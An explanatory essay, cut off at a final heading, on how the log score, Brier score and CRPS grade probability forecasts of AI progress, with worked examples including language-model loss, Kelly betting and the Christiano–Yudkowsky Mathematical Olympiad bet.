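# Scoring forecasts of AI progress with the log score: what it rewards and how it misleads

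## What it means to score a probability

A probability forecast states how likely something is to happen. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, so that people can compare forecasters or follow one forecaster over time. Meteorologists developed many of these formulas to grade weather forecasts, and people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same ones. The log score, one of the oldest, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Machine-learning researchers use it to train language models, with the sign reversed, and call it log loss or cross-entropy.

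Defenders of the log score think it is the right measure of a forecast. Critics prefer scores that limit the penalty for one bad forecast, or that give credit for coming close. A third group cares more about whether a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen over many questions than about any single outcome.

### Three kinds of AI forecast

A forecaster might be asked three kinds of question about a hypothetical benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which developers report the percentage that their models solve. The forecaster answers a yes/no question, such as "Will any model solve more than 80% by the end of 2027?", with a single probability. The answer to "What will the best result be at the end of 2027?" is a number, so the forecaster spreads probability over all the possible percentages. The answer to "When will a model first pass 80%?" is a date, so the forecaster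 spreads probability over time.

A forecast that spreads probability over dates also gives a yes/no forecast for every deadline. For example, the probability that an event happens by the end of 2027 is the total probability on dates up to then. Forecasting sites also run multiple-choice questions, which work like yes/no questions with more options. In every case, someone must officially decide the outcome, which forecasters call resolving the question, before anyone can compute a score.

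### Why the obvious rule fails

The simplest rule would set your score equal to the probability you gave to what happened. If you put 80% on an event, you get 0.8 if it occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Higher is better, so people who lean toward the correct outcome outscore those who lean away from it.

Suppose a forecast's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, reporting 90% gives 0.66, and reporting 100% gives 0.70. Someone who believes p and reports q has an expected score of (1 − p) + q(2p − 1). This is a straight line in q, so its highest point is at one end, and the best report is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it.

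Scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome rewards exaggeration even when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Reporting those beliefs scores 0.54 on average, while reporting 100% sun scores 0.70. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, shows the same incentive with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who reports 5% has an expected score of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for reporting the true chance.

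Brier (1950) already complained, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, that weather forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" because they often found it easier to analyse the scoring than the weather.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The percentage of calls that a forecaster gets right, a very common measure, is proper but not strictly proper. It counts a call as correct whenever the favoured outcome happens, so someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 whether they report 51%, 70% or 99%. Reporting 70% is as good as any other report, but the forecaster has no reason to prefer it to 99%.

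### Log loss and the price of a wrong probability

Taking the logarithm of the probability is enough to repair the obvious rule. If q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, then

log loss = −log₂ q = log₂(1/q).

Lower is better for this quantity. The log score is the same quantity without the minus sign, so a higher log score is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that both conventions are in use, so readers have to check the sign in each source.

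The log loss of a single outcome is also called its surprisal, and with base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits. An outcome that the forecaster thought certain has a surprisal of 0 bits. A coin flip has 1 bit, an event given a 1 in 8 chance has 3 bits, and an event that the forecaster called impossible has infinitely many. Changing the base changes only the unit. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Metaculus uses natural logarithms for its basic log score, so an outcome given a 1% chance scores −4.6 there, which is a log loss of 6.64 bits.

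Three averages of this quantity carry most of the theory. Write pᵢ for the true chance of outcome i and qᵢ for the forecast.

- Entropy: H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is the average log loss of a forecaster whose probabilities are right.
- Cross-entropy: H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ. This is the average log loss when outcomes follow p and the forecast states q.
- KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler): D(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ). This is the extra log loss that comes from stating the wrong probabilities.

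If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits. This is the entropy, and no forecaster can average less. A forecaster who says 90% will average the cross-entropy, which is 0.7 × 0.152 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.103 bits. The difference, 0.222 bits per question, is the KL divergence. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would average exactly 1 bit, so the forecaster who says 90% does worse than that despite leaning the right way.

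Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Seven times in ten it happens, and a forecaster who said 90% scores 0.36 bits higher than one who said 70%. The other three times, the forecaster who said 90% scores 1.58 bits lower. Exaggerating therefore lowers the forecaster's average score, even though it raises the score on most questions.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not a one-off event in AI has a "true chance". Neyman gives two readings of the divergence. If p describes how the world behaves, the divergence is the expected loss in score from being mistaken. If p is only the forecaster's private belief, the divergence is the loss the forecaster expects from reporting something else. Properness depends on the second reading.

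The proof that honesty minimises expected log loss is short. For a yes/no event, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects, in nats,

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)),

which is negative when q is below p, zero at q = p and positive above it. The expected loss therefore falls until the report equals the belief and rises afterwards, so the minimum is unique and the rule is strictly proper.

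The same conclusion holds for any number of outcomes because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = qᵢ/pᵢ and averaging over the outcomes the forecaster thinks possible gives Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0. The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence (in nats), so the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p.

Under Metaculus's Baseline score, users get the highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. On yes/no questions, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the user gave to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast scores 0. A user who believes 80% and reports it will score +68 or −132, with an expected score of +27.8. If the same user reports 90%, the possible scores are +85 and −232, and the expected score falls to +21.4. The 6.4-point loss is 100 times the KL divergence between the two probabilities, which is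 0.064 bits.

### The same formula inside a language model

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss over a very large body of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write the loss in this form in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. In effect, the model is a forecaster that answers a multiple-choice question at every token and receives a log loss each time.

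Claude Shannon treated text this way in 1948, before computers could do it. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which introduced entropy into the theory of communication, describes English as a source that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it. Shannon's first-order approximation draws each letter independently at its normal frequency in English. E has a probability of 0.12 and W has 0.02, so their surprisals are 3.1 and 5.6 bits. Taking the preceding letters into account changes those probabilities and, on average, lowers the surprisal.

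Improving a model cannot lower its expected loss to zero. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the expected loss of any model exactly into an entropy, which depends only on the task, and a KL divergence, which a better model can reduce. The expected loss therefore cannot fall below the entropy. For example, a sentence may continue in several reasonable ways, and even a perfect model would have to divide its probability among them.

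The loss alone does not show how high that floor is. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that the loss on a single word does not reveal how much of it was unavoidable. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the floor by training models on more and more text and treating each loss as an upper bound on the entropy. Anyone grading a human forecaster cannot do the same, because there is no more text to train on. A log loss of 3.3 bits on an AI question may mean that the forecast was poor or that the outcome really was unlikely.

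Because AI developers report these losses, log loss in AI forecasting can be either the forecaster's score or the quantity being forecast, and the two roles are easy to confuse. For years developers have predicted the loss of larger models from a scaling law, a fitted curve on which loss falls as a power of model size. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the law breaks down at very large sizes, where loss falls more slowly than the curve implies. This finding is about the models' loss, and a forecaster who had trusted the curve could have been badly wrong about it.

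Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a new model will reach a test loss below 2.0 nats per token, and the model reaches 1.9. The test loss of 1.9 measures how well the model predicts text. The forecaster's log loss is log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits, which depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A 20% forecast about chip sales that came true would get the same score.

Developers often quote perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so a loss of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so a forecasting question about it has to specify the tokenization or the answer will mean little.

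### Brier score, CRPS and densities

The main rival to log loss on yes/no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability of the event and its outcome:

Brier score = (q − y)², with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not.

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1. Brier's original version added the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every category (rain and no rain, for example), so it ranged from 0 to 2. Some authors still use that version, which doubles the score of every yes/no forecast.

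The Brier score is also strictly proper. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the second term is zero only when q = p. Expected log loss also has an unavoidable part and a penalty for reporting the wrong probability, and Waghmare and Ziegel define these two parts for every scoring rule. The two rules measure the penalty differently, as the expected scores for an event with a true chance of 70% show.

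| Report | Obvious rule (higher is better) | Log loss in bits (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.881 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 1.103 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | infinite | 0.30 |

If the true probability is 70%, forecasts of 50% and 90% do equally badly on average under the Brier score, since both are 20 points off. Under the log score, the 90% forecast does worse. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

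For a number or a date, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, and let y be the actual result. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. In words, take every threshold x, treat "will the result be x or less?" as a yes/no question, and add up the Brier scores. Suppose a forecaster puts half the probability on a benchmark result of 70% and half on 80%, and the result is 80%. Between 70 and 80 the gap is one half, so the CRPS is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points. Had the misplaced half been on 40%, the CRPS would have been 10 points, while the log loss would have been 1 bit in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery point out that for a forecast of one number with no spread the CRPS is simply the absolute error, which makes it easy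 to compare a probabilistic forecast with a plain guess.

The log score needs a small change before it can handle numbers and dates, because any exact value on a continuous scale has probability zero. The forecaster supplies a density f, meaning probability per unit, and the log loss is −log₂ f(y), where y is the actual outcome. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the 24 months of 2027 and 2028, and the event happens in that period, the density is 1/24 per month and the log loss is 4.58 bits. In years, the same forecast has a density of 1/2 per year and a log loss of 1 bit. Only differences between forecasts scored in the same unit are therefore meaningful. A rival who spread probability evenly over six months that included the event would have a log loss 2 bits lower in either unit. In years, that log loss would be −1 bit, which is possible because a density can exceed 1.

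Forecasters can also exploit density scoring when results come in round figures, as benchmark percentages do. A forecaster can put a tall, narrow spike of density on each round value and get an excellent score while knowing very little. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a forecasting challenge in 2005. It disappears if the organisers score probabilities for the round values themselves, or use the CRPS. Metaculus reduces the problem by capping the density, and it adds a thin uniform layer to every forecast so that no outcome has a density of zero.

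All of these rules score one forecast at a time. Calibration, by contrast, is a property of many forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. A single resolved question provides very little evidence about calibration.

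## The case for the log score

I. J. Good proposed the log score in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 and published it in 1952 in *Rational Decisions*. The paper offers a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and mentions a link with information theory. Metaculus now bases all its scores on the log score. Its Peer score, for instance, is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. The site ranks tournament entrants by a weighted sum of their Peer scores.

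A forecaster who always stated the true probabilities would score best, on average, under any strictly proper rule. Real forecasters don't, so different rules can rank them differently. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives an example in which a quantity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters centre their curves correctly but get the width wrong by the same factor. If one says 2 and the other says 0.5, the expected log loss is 0.7 bits lower for the overcautious forecaster, while the expected CRPS is slightly better for the overconfident one (0.61 against 0.66, lower being better). Properness alone can't settle which of them did better, so supporters of the log score need further arguments.

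### Adding up a record

A forecaster's log losses on independent questions add up to the log loss on the whole set of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster answered three independent questions and gave 60%, 80% and 30% to what happened. The log losses are 0.74, 0.32 and 1.74 bits, which total 2.80. The forecaster also gave a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 14.4% to the whole set of outcomes, and the log loss of 14.4% is also 2.80 bits. The total therefore measures how likely the forecaster thought it was that everything would turn out as it did, which Greenberg (2018) calls a very intuitive interpretation in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*.

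A rival who gave the same outcomes 50%, 90% and 10% would have given the whole record a probability of 4.5%, a log loss of 4.47 bits. The first forecaster's loss is 1.68 bits lower, which is the base-2 logarithm of 14.4/4.5 = 3.2. This ratio is a Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. A reader who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to have the right probabilities should now favour the first by 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. A reader who began at 10 to 1 for the rival should still favour the rival, by about 3 to 1.

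Du notes that the log score is the only score consistent with judging forecasters by likelihood, which is how Bayesian inference judges hypotheses. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019) makes this a requirement: if an outcome supports one forecast over another, the supported forecast should count as more accurate. The economist Reinhard Selten, whose axioms lead to the Brier score instead, accepted the connection with likelihood but still thought the log score "not really recommendable".

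The arithmetic above assumes that the questions are independent. Forecasters don't need this assumption if the questions resolve one at a time and they update after each one, because each forecast is then conditional on the earlier outcomes, and conditional probabilities multiply in the same way. McCutcheon gives the example of a 64-player knockout tournament, which could go 2⁶³ ways, too many to list. A forecaster who gives a probability for each match once the players are known makes only 63 forecasts, and their log losses add up to the log loss of the whole tournament. But if someone answers several linked questions on the same day, the sum no longer equals the log loss of the record.

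Brier scores don't add up like this. In another of McCutcheon's examples, one forecaster gives a 1/2 chance of rain in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, and another gives 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. An organiser could score this as two yes/no questions or as one question with four possible answers.

| Lower is better | Forecasts of 1/2 and 1/2 | Forecasts of 1/3 and 4/5 |
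|---|---|---|
| Log loss, two questions added | 2.00 bits | 1.91 bits |
| Log loss, one four-way question | 2.00 bits | 1.91 bits |
| Brier score, two questions added | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Brier score, one four-way question | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Under the Brier score, the winner depends on how the organiser wrote the questions. This could happen in an AI tournament that asks whether two laboratories will each release a model by some date.

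### Scoring only what happened

A scoring rule is local if it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) contrasts local rules with rules that also reward other features of a forecast, such as its shape. The log score is local, but the Brier score is not local on questions with three or more possible answers, because it also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

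With more than two outcomes, the log score is the only proper local rule, apart from changes of unit and constants that the forecaster can't affect. In *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011), Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry credit this result to a 1979 paper by José Bernardo. McCutcheon traces it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. They assumed that the score varies smoothly with the probability, but McCutcheon shows that the theorem holds without that assumption. For densities, the log score is likewise the only proper rule that depends only on the density's value at the outcome, a result given in *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), also by Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry.

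The smooth case has a short proof. Suppose a rule charges f(x) when the forecaster gave probability x to what happened, and a forecaster believes that three outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Starting from an honest report, the forecaster moves a tiny amount ε from outcome 2 to outcome 1. The expected loss changes by about

ε × [p₁f′(p₁) − p₂f′(p₂)].

If the bracket were not zero, a small move in one direction would lower the expected loss, and the honest forecast would not be the best one. So p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂). The third outcome can take whatever probability is left over, so this must hold for every pair p₁ and p₂ that adds up to less than 1. Therefore xf′(x) must be the same constant for every x, say −c. Then f′(x) = −c/x, and if the loss is zero when the right answer was given probability 1, f(x) = −c ln x, where c only sets the unit.

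The argument fails when there are only two outcomes. Any probability the forecaster takes from "yes" goes to "no", so p₂ is always 1 − p₁, and honesty requires only that pf′(p) = (1 − p)f′(1 − p). This condition relates f′ at each probability only to f′ at its complement. The Brier score satisfies it, since f(x) = (1 − x)² makes both sides −2p(1 − p). McCutcheon gives an odder rule that is also strictly proper for yes/no questions. It adds a penalty to the Brier score, which is 0 if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above two thirds, 1 if the probability was between one third and two thirds, and 3 if it was below one third. Every rule is local on a yes/no question, because the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other.

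So locality gives no reason to prefer the log score on a single yes/no question about AI. A supporter can reply that ten yes/no questions are also one question with 1,024 possible answers, one for each combination of outcomes. McCutcheon holds that a forecaster's inaccuracy on several independent questions should depend only on the probability given to the combination that occurred. Suppose the total penalty is the sum of the penalties on each question, and f(x) is the penalty for giving probability x to the actual outcome. Then for two questions with probabilities x and y, f(x) + f(y) can depend only on the product xy, and among decreasing functions only logarithmic ones meet that condition.

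An example from McCutcheon shows why someone might want a local score. A person tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 70% chance, but Amy thinks the die, if rolled, has a 1 in 3 chance of showing six, and Beatrice thinks 1 in 2. The coin lands heads. On the three outcomes (heads, tails then six, tails then another number), Amy has a Brier score of 0.140 and Beatrice has 0.135. Amy does worse because of her forecast for a die that nobody rolled. Under the log score, they tie at 0.51 bits.

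This is a good argument when the other answers have no natural order. It's weaker for numbers and dates, where many people want to credit near misses. Du attacks the CRPS on that ground too. Suppose the best result on a benchmark turns out to be 50%. One forecaster had put half the probability on 40% and half on 60%, and another had put half on 50% and half on 80%. Only the second gave the actual result any probability, but the first gets the better CRPS, 5 points against 7.5 (lower is better). Du shows that a forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome lands on its median, even if it gave the median no probability. A supporter of the CRPS would answer that both of the first forecaster's values were only 10 points off.

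Du's other complaint about the CRPS is that its ranking of two forecasts can depend on the scale used, which matters a good deal for AI. In Du's example, the CRPS ranking of two wind speed forecasts reverses for some outcomes when the forecasts are restated in terms of wind power, which grows with the cube of speed. Forecasts of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, have the same problem. Suppose one person forecasts 10²⁵ operations and another 3 × 10²⁶, each giving only a single number, and the answer is 10²⁶. For such forecasts the CRPS is the absolute error. The first forecast is closer when the error is measured in operations (0.9 × 10²⁶ against 2 × 10²⁶) but further away when it is measured in powers of ten (1 against 0.48). For forecasts that spread their probability, the difference in log loss is the same on either scale, because changing the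 scale multiplies both densities at the outcome by the same factor.

### Money and message length

The log score also measures how fast a bettor's money grows. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from its own probabilities, so that a stake on a 50% event pays back double. In Kelly betting, named after the engineer John Kelly, a bettor divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecast, and does the same on the next question. Each time, the outcome that occurs multiplies the bettor's money by the probability the bettor gave it, divided by the probability the bookmaker gave it. The number of times the money has doubled is the base-2 logarithm of its total growth, which equals the bookmaker's total log loss minus the bettor's, in bits.

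If the bookmaker says 50% and the bettor says 70%, the bettor's wealth multiplies by 1.4 when the event happens and by 0.6 when it doesn't. If events like this happen 70% of the time, the bettor gains 0.119 bits per bet on average, doubling their money about every eight bets. A bettor who says 90% multiplies their wealth by 1.8 or 0.2 and loses 0.103 bits per bet on average, halving their money about every ten bets. A bettor who puts nothing on an outcome loses everything if it happens, and supporters of the log score use this to justify its infinite penalty for calling that outcome impossible.

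This gives the score a concrete meaning but doesn't rule out other scores. Du acknowledges that other proper rules equal the profit in other decision problems. Greenberg describes the log score as the satisfaction of a bettor who values every doubling of wealth equally. That description doesn't fit someone who stakes a fixed sum on each forecast or uses forecasts to plan a budget.

The interpretation of log loss as a code length goes back to Shannon. Suppose you want to send a short message saying which of four laboratories has the best model, and you think their chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The code with the shortest expected length uses 0, 10, 110 and 111, with the shortest codeword for the most likely answer. The lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 binary digits, which are the log losses of the four outcomes. If your probabilities are right, your messages will average 1.75 digits. If the four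 laboratories are equally likely to lead, your messages will average 2.25 digits when 2 would have been enough, and the extra quarter of a digit is the KL divergence. (When the probabilities aren't powers of one half, the ideal lengths aren't whole numbers, but coding many outcomes together gets very close to them.) Similarly, a language model with a loss of 3 bits per token could compress the text it is scored on to about 3 binary digits per token.

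McCutcheon reaches the same quantity through a guessing game. Someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024, and you find it with yes/no questions. "Is it greater than 512?" gives you 1 bit whatever the answer, because it doubles the probability you give to the true number. "Is it greater than 256?" gives you 2 bits if the answer is no but only 0.415 if it is yes, for an average of 0.811. Log loss measures, in bits, how much the forecaster still had to learn from the outcome, so it is low for forecasters who already knew a lot about the future.

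### Small probabilities

Suppose an AI accident has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. One forecaster says 0.01% and another says 5%. The KL divergence is 0.052 bits for the 0.01% forecast and 0.036 bits for the 5% forecast, so the log score puts the 5% forecaster ahead. The Brier score reverses the order, with penalties of 0.0001 and 0.0016. The two scores disagree because the Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the true probability, which is less than one percentage point for the 0.01% forecast, while the log score is sensitive to their ratio, and 0.01% is too low by a factor of 100.

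Seismologists often face this problem. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Serafini, Naylor and colleagues consider an event with a true chance of 0.1%, close to the estimate for a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck the Italian city. On average, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true chance, so a seismologist who called the earthquake impossible would beat one who said 0.3%. Serafini and colleagues warn that overconfidence in an alarm system may put lives at risk, and they advise choosing the score to suit the task. Neyman likewise recommends the log score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

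The same applies near 100%. Metaculus warns its users that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises their score by only about 0.013 bits if they are right and lowers it by 3.3 bits if they are wrong. The move improves their expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below about 0.4%.

The log score can expose a forecaster who was too dismissive of rare events only after one occurs. If 100 independent questions each have a 1% chance of a yes, there is a 37% chance that all of them resolve no. A forecaster who said 0.01% every time would then finish 7.4 bits ahead of one who said 5%, which is a Bayes factor of about 170 in favour of the worse forecaster. The ranking is right on average because a single yes lowers the 0.01% forecaster's score by 9 bits relative to the other's. People who forecast AI disasters may have to wait a long time for that correction, since it requires a disaster.

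### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, used the log score in a public disagreement. In November 2021 they had argued about whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

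The stake was credibility, measured in bits:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit on Christiano.
- If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits on Yudkowsky.

The lopsided scores are fair, since both forecasters thought a no was much more likely. Christiano would gain 0.04 bits on average by his own probabilities, and Yudkowsky would gain 0.05 bits on average by his. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability if he wanted more credit for a win. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits from a yes, but Christiano would have gained 0.44 bits from a no.

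One reader of the post checked the numbers with play money. Each man started with 1,000 units, and they bet at 9 to 1, with Christiano risking 333 and Yudkowsky 37. Yudkowsky would end up with twice as much as Christiano if the answer was yes, and Christiano would end up with 1.08 times as much as Yudkowsky if it was no.

Christiano first wrote that people who gave him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him after a yes, and give him 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky after a no. Another reader objected that this was far too strong and suggested factors of about 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano moved the advice to a footnote and added that, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question, it would be reasonable not to update much either way. In the post's third footnote, he offered Yudkowsky more credit for a bet on the contest's hardest problem,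 to which Christiano gave a 4% probability. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that, so the log score can't be used to compare them on it.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google reported gold-level results. One commenter under the post thought OpenAI's announcement was close to a win for Yudkowsky but didn't yet meet the terms. Another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's own wording, which was about whether the technical capability existed by the end of 2025. A prediction market on the question jumped to 93% and later resolved yes, and a commenter there reported that Christiano had confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won the bit.

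For a reader who thought the two men equally reliable on this question, 1 bit moves the odds from even to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who trusted Christiano four times as much should still trust him twice as much. This assumes that each man's number followed from his wider view of AI. In reply to the objection, Christiano said that the bet compared a few hours of thought on each side, while people want to know whose model of AI is right. If careful work would have brought Christiano's view to 12% and Yudkowsky's to 14%, the gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of only 1.17, or 0.22 bits.

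The medal is also evidence about AI, regardless of who forecast it better. Christiano wrote in advance that a win would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. In log odds, these are increases of 1 bit and 1.2 bits. He also listed questions on which a win would be little evidence, including whether progress is smooth in fields where many people already work, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving.

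Yudkowsky's 16% wasn't an especially good forecast either. Its surprisal was 2.64 bits, compared with 3.64 for Christiano's 8% and 1 for a 50% forecast. A commenter who put the chance at 30% scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky. When asked for their reasoning, the commenter offered little beyond an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought.

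## The case for bounded scores and for crediting near misses

Log loss has no upper limit, and many people prefer the Brier score because they don't think one bad forecast should be able to ruin a whole record. For numbers and dates, they usually favour the CRPS because it credits near misses.

### Forecasts of zero

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes/no questions about AI, giving the actual outcome 90% on 99 of them and 0% on the last. The forecaster's average log loss is infinite, so they rank below someone who said 50% every time and averaged 1 bit. The same forecaster's average Brier score is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the person who said 50%. Under the log score, two forecasters who each made one such mistake would tie at infinity, however different their other forecasts were.

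Reinhard Selten objected to the log score's unbounded penalty in 1998. If an event has a one in a million chance and a theory assigns it zero probability, the theory is almost exactly right, yet its expected log loss is infinite. Selten thought that using the log score meant accepting that tiny differences between tiny probabilities matter a great deal, a value judgement he rejected.

Neutrality, one of Selten's axioms for the Brier score, requires the expected extra loss from saying r when the truth is p to equal the expected extra loss from saying p when the truth is r. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits Selten with proving that only the Brier score meets this condition, and Leonard Savage with an earlier proof for yes/no questions. The log score is far from symmetric. If the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says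 zero, the expected extra loss is infinite, but if the event is impossible and the forecaster says 0.1%, it is 0.0014 bits. Under the Brier score, it is one millionth in both cases.

A supporter of the log score can reply that these two mistakes are different, because a single occurrence proves a forecast of zero wrong, while no observation could prove a forecast of 0.1% wrong. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, adds that Laplace's rule of succession already gives a reason not to forecast zero. The rule estimates an event's chance as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s occurrences in n trials, so after ten years without an event, the estimated chance for the next year is still 1 in 12.

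*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) describes a simulation in which the infinite penalty is useful. Half of the simulated matches are certain home wins, and the other half have a 90% chance of a home win and a 10% chance of a draw. One forecaster always knows which kind of match is coming, and the other always states the wrong kind. Eventually a match ends in a draw that the second forecaster had called impossible, and log loss correctly ranks that forecaster below the first from then on. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster can still finish ahead in a series of more than 20 matches if there is only one draw.

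This is a good defence when forecasters mean their zeros literally. But people who type 0% on a forecasting site often mean only "very unlikely", and the site has to decide how to handle those zeros.

### Limits on forecasts and limits on scores

Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. If the forecaster with 100 questions had said 0.1% instead of zero, the average log loss would have been 0.25 bits, far better than the 1 bit for saying 50% every time. But a single miss can still lower a forecaster's total score a lot. The worst possible Baseline score under these limits is −897, and the average on yes/no questions was +13 as of November 2023. A forecaster who held the wrong extreme the whole time a question was open would need about 69 average questions to make up for it.

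The limits don't give forecasters a reason to misreport probabilities that fall within them. Someone who believes 0.01% does best by reporting 0.1%, the nearest permitted value, which lowers their expected score by about 0.001 bits per question compared with reporting 0.01%. Their forecast is then indistinguishable from that of someone who believes 0.1%.

FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, limited the penalty by using a log score that could not fall below −10, as *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes. In natural logs, a forecast scores −10 when it gives the actual outcome a probability of about 0.0045%. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out that this cutoff makes the score improper.

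Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.01% chance. Reporting that honestly has an expected loss of 0.00102 nats. Reporting zero has a loss of 10 nats if the event happens and none if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.00100 nats. Zero is therefore the better report, as it is for any belief below about 0.012%. Metaculus doesn't create this incentive, because forecasters can't report less than 0.1% and so can't gain from putting more than 99.9% on the event not happening.

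On questions about numbers and dates, Metaculus adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every forecast's density and caps the density at about 35. On this scale, a forecast spread evenly over the question's range has a density of about 1. A forecast that misses the outcome completely therefore scores at most about 6.6 bits below the even forecast.

Metaculus describes the resulting score as proper, which is true if the forecast is the curve with the layer included. If the forecast is the curve as submitted, forecasters have a slight incentive to submit one a little narrower than they believe, so that the added layer brings it back to their beliefs. The gain is at most log₂ 1.01, or 0.014 bits, which seems too small to be worth the effort.

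### Errors of the same size

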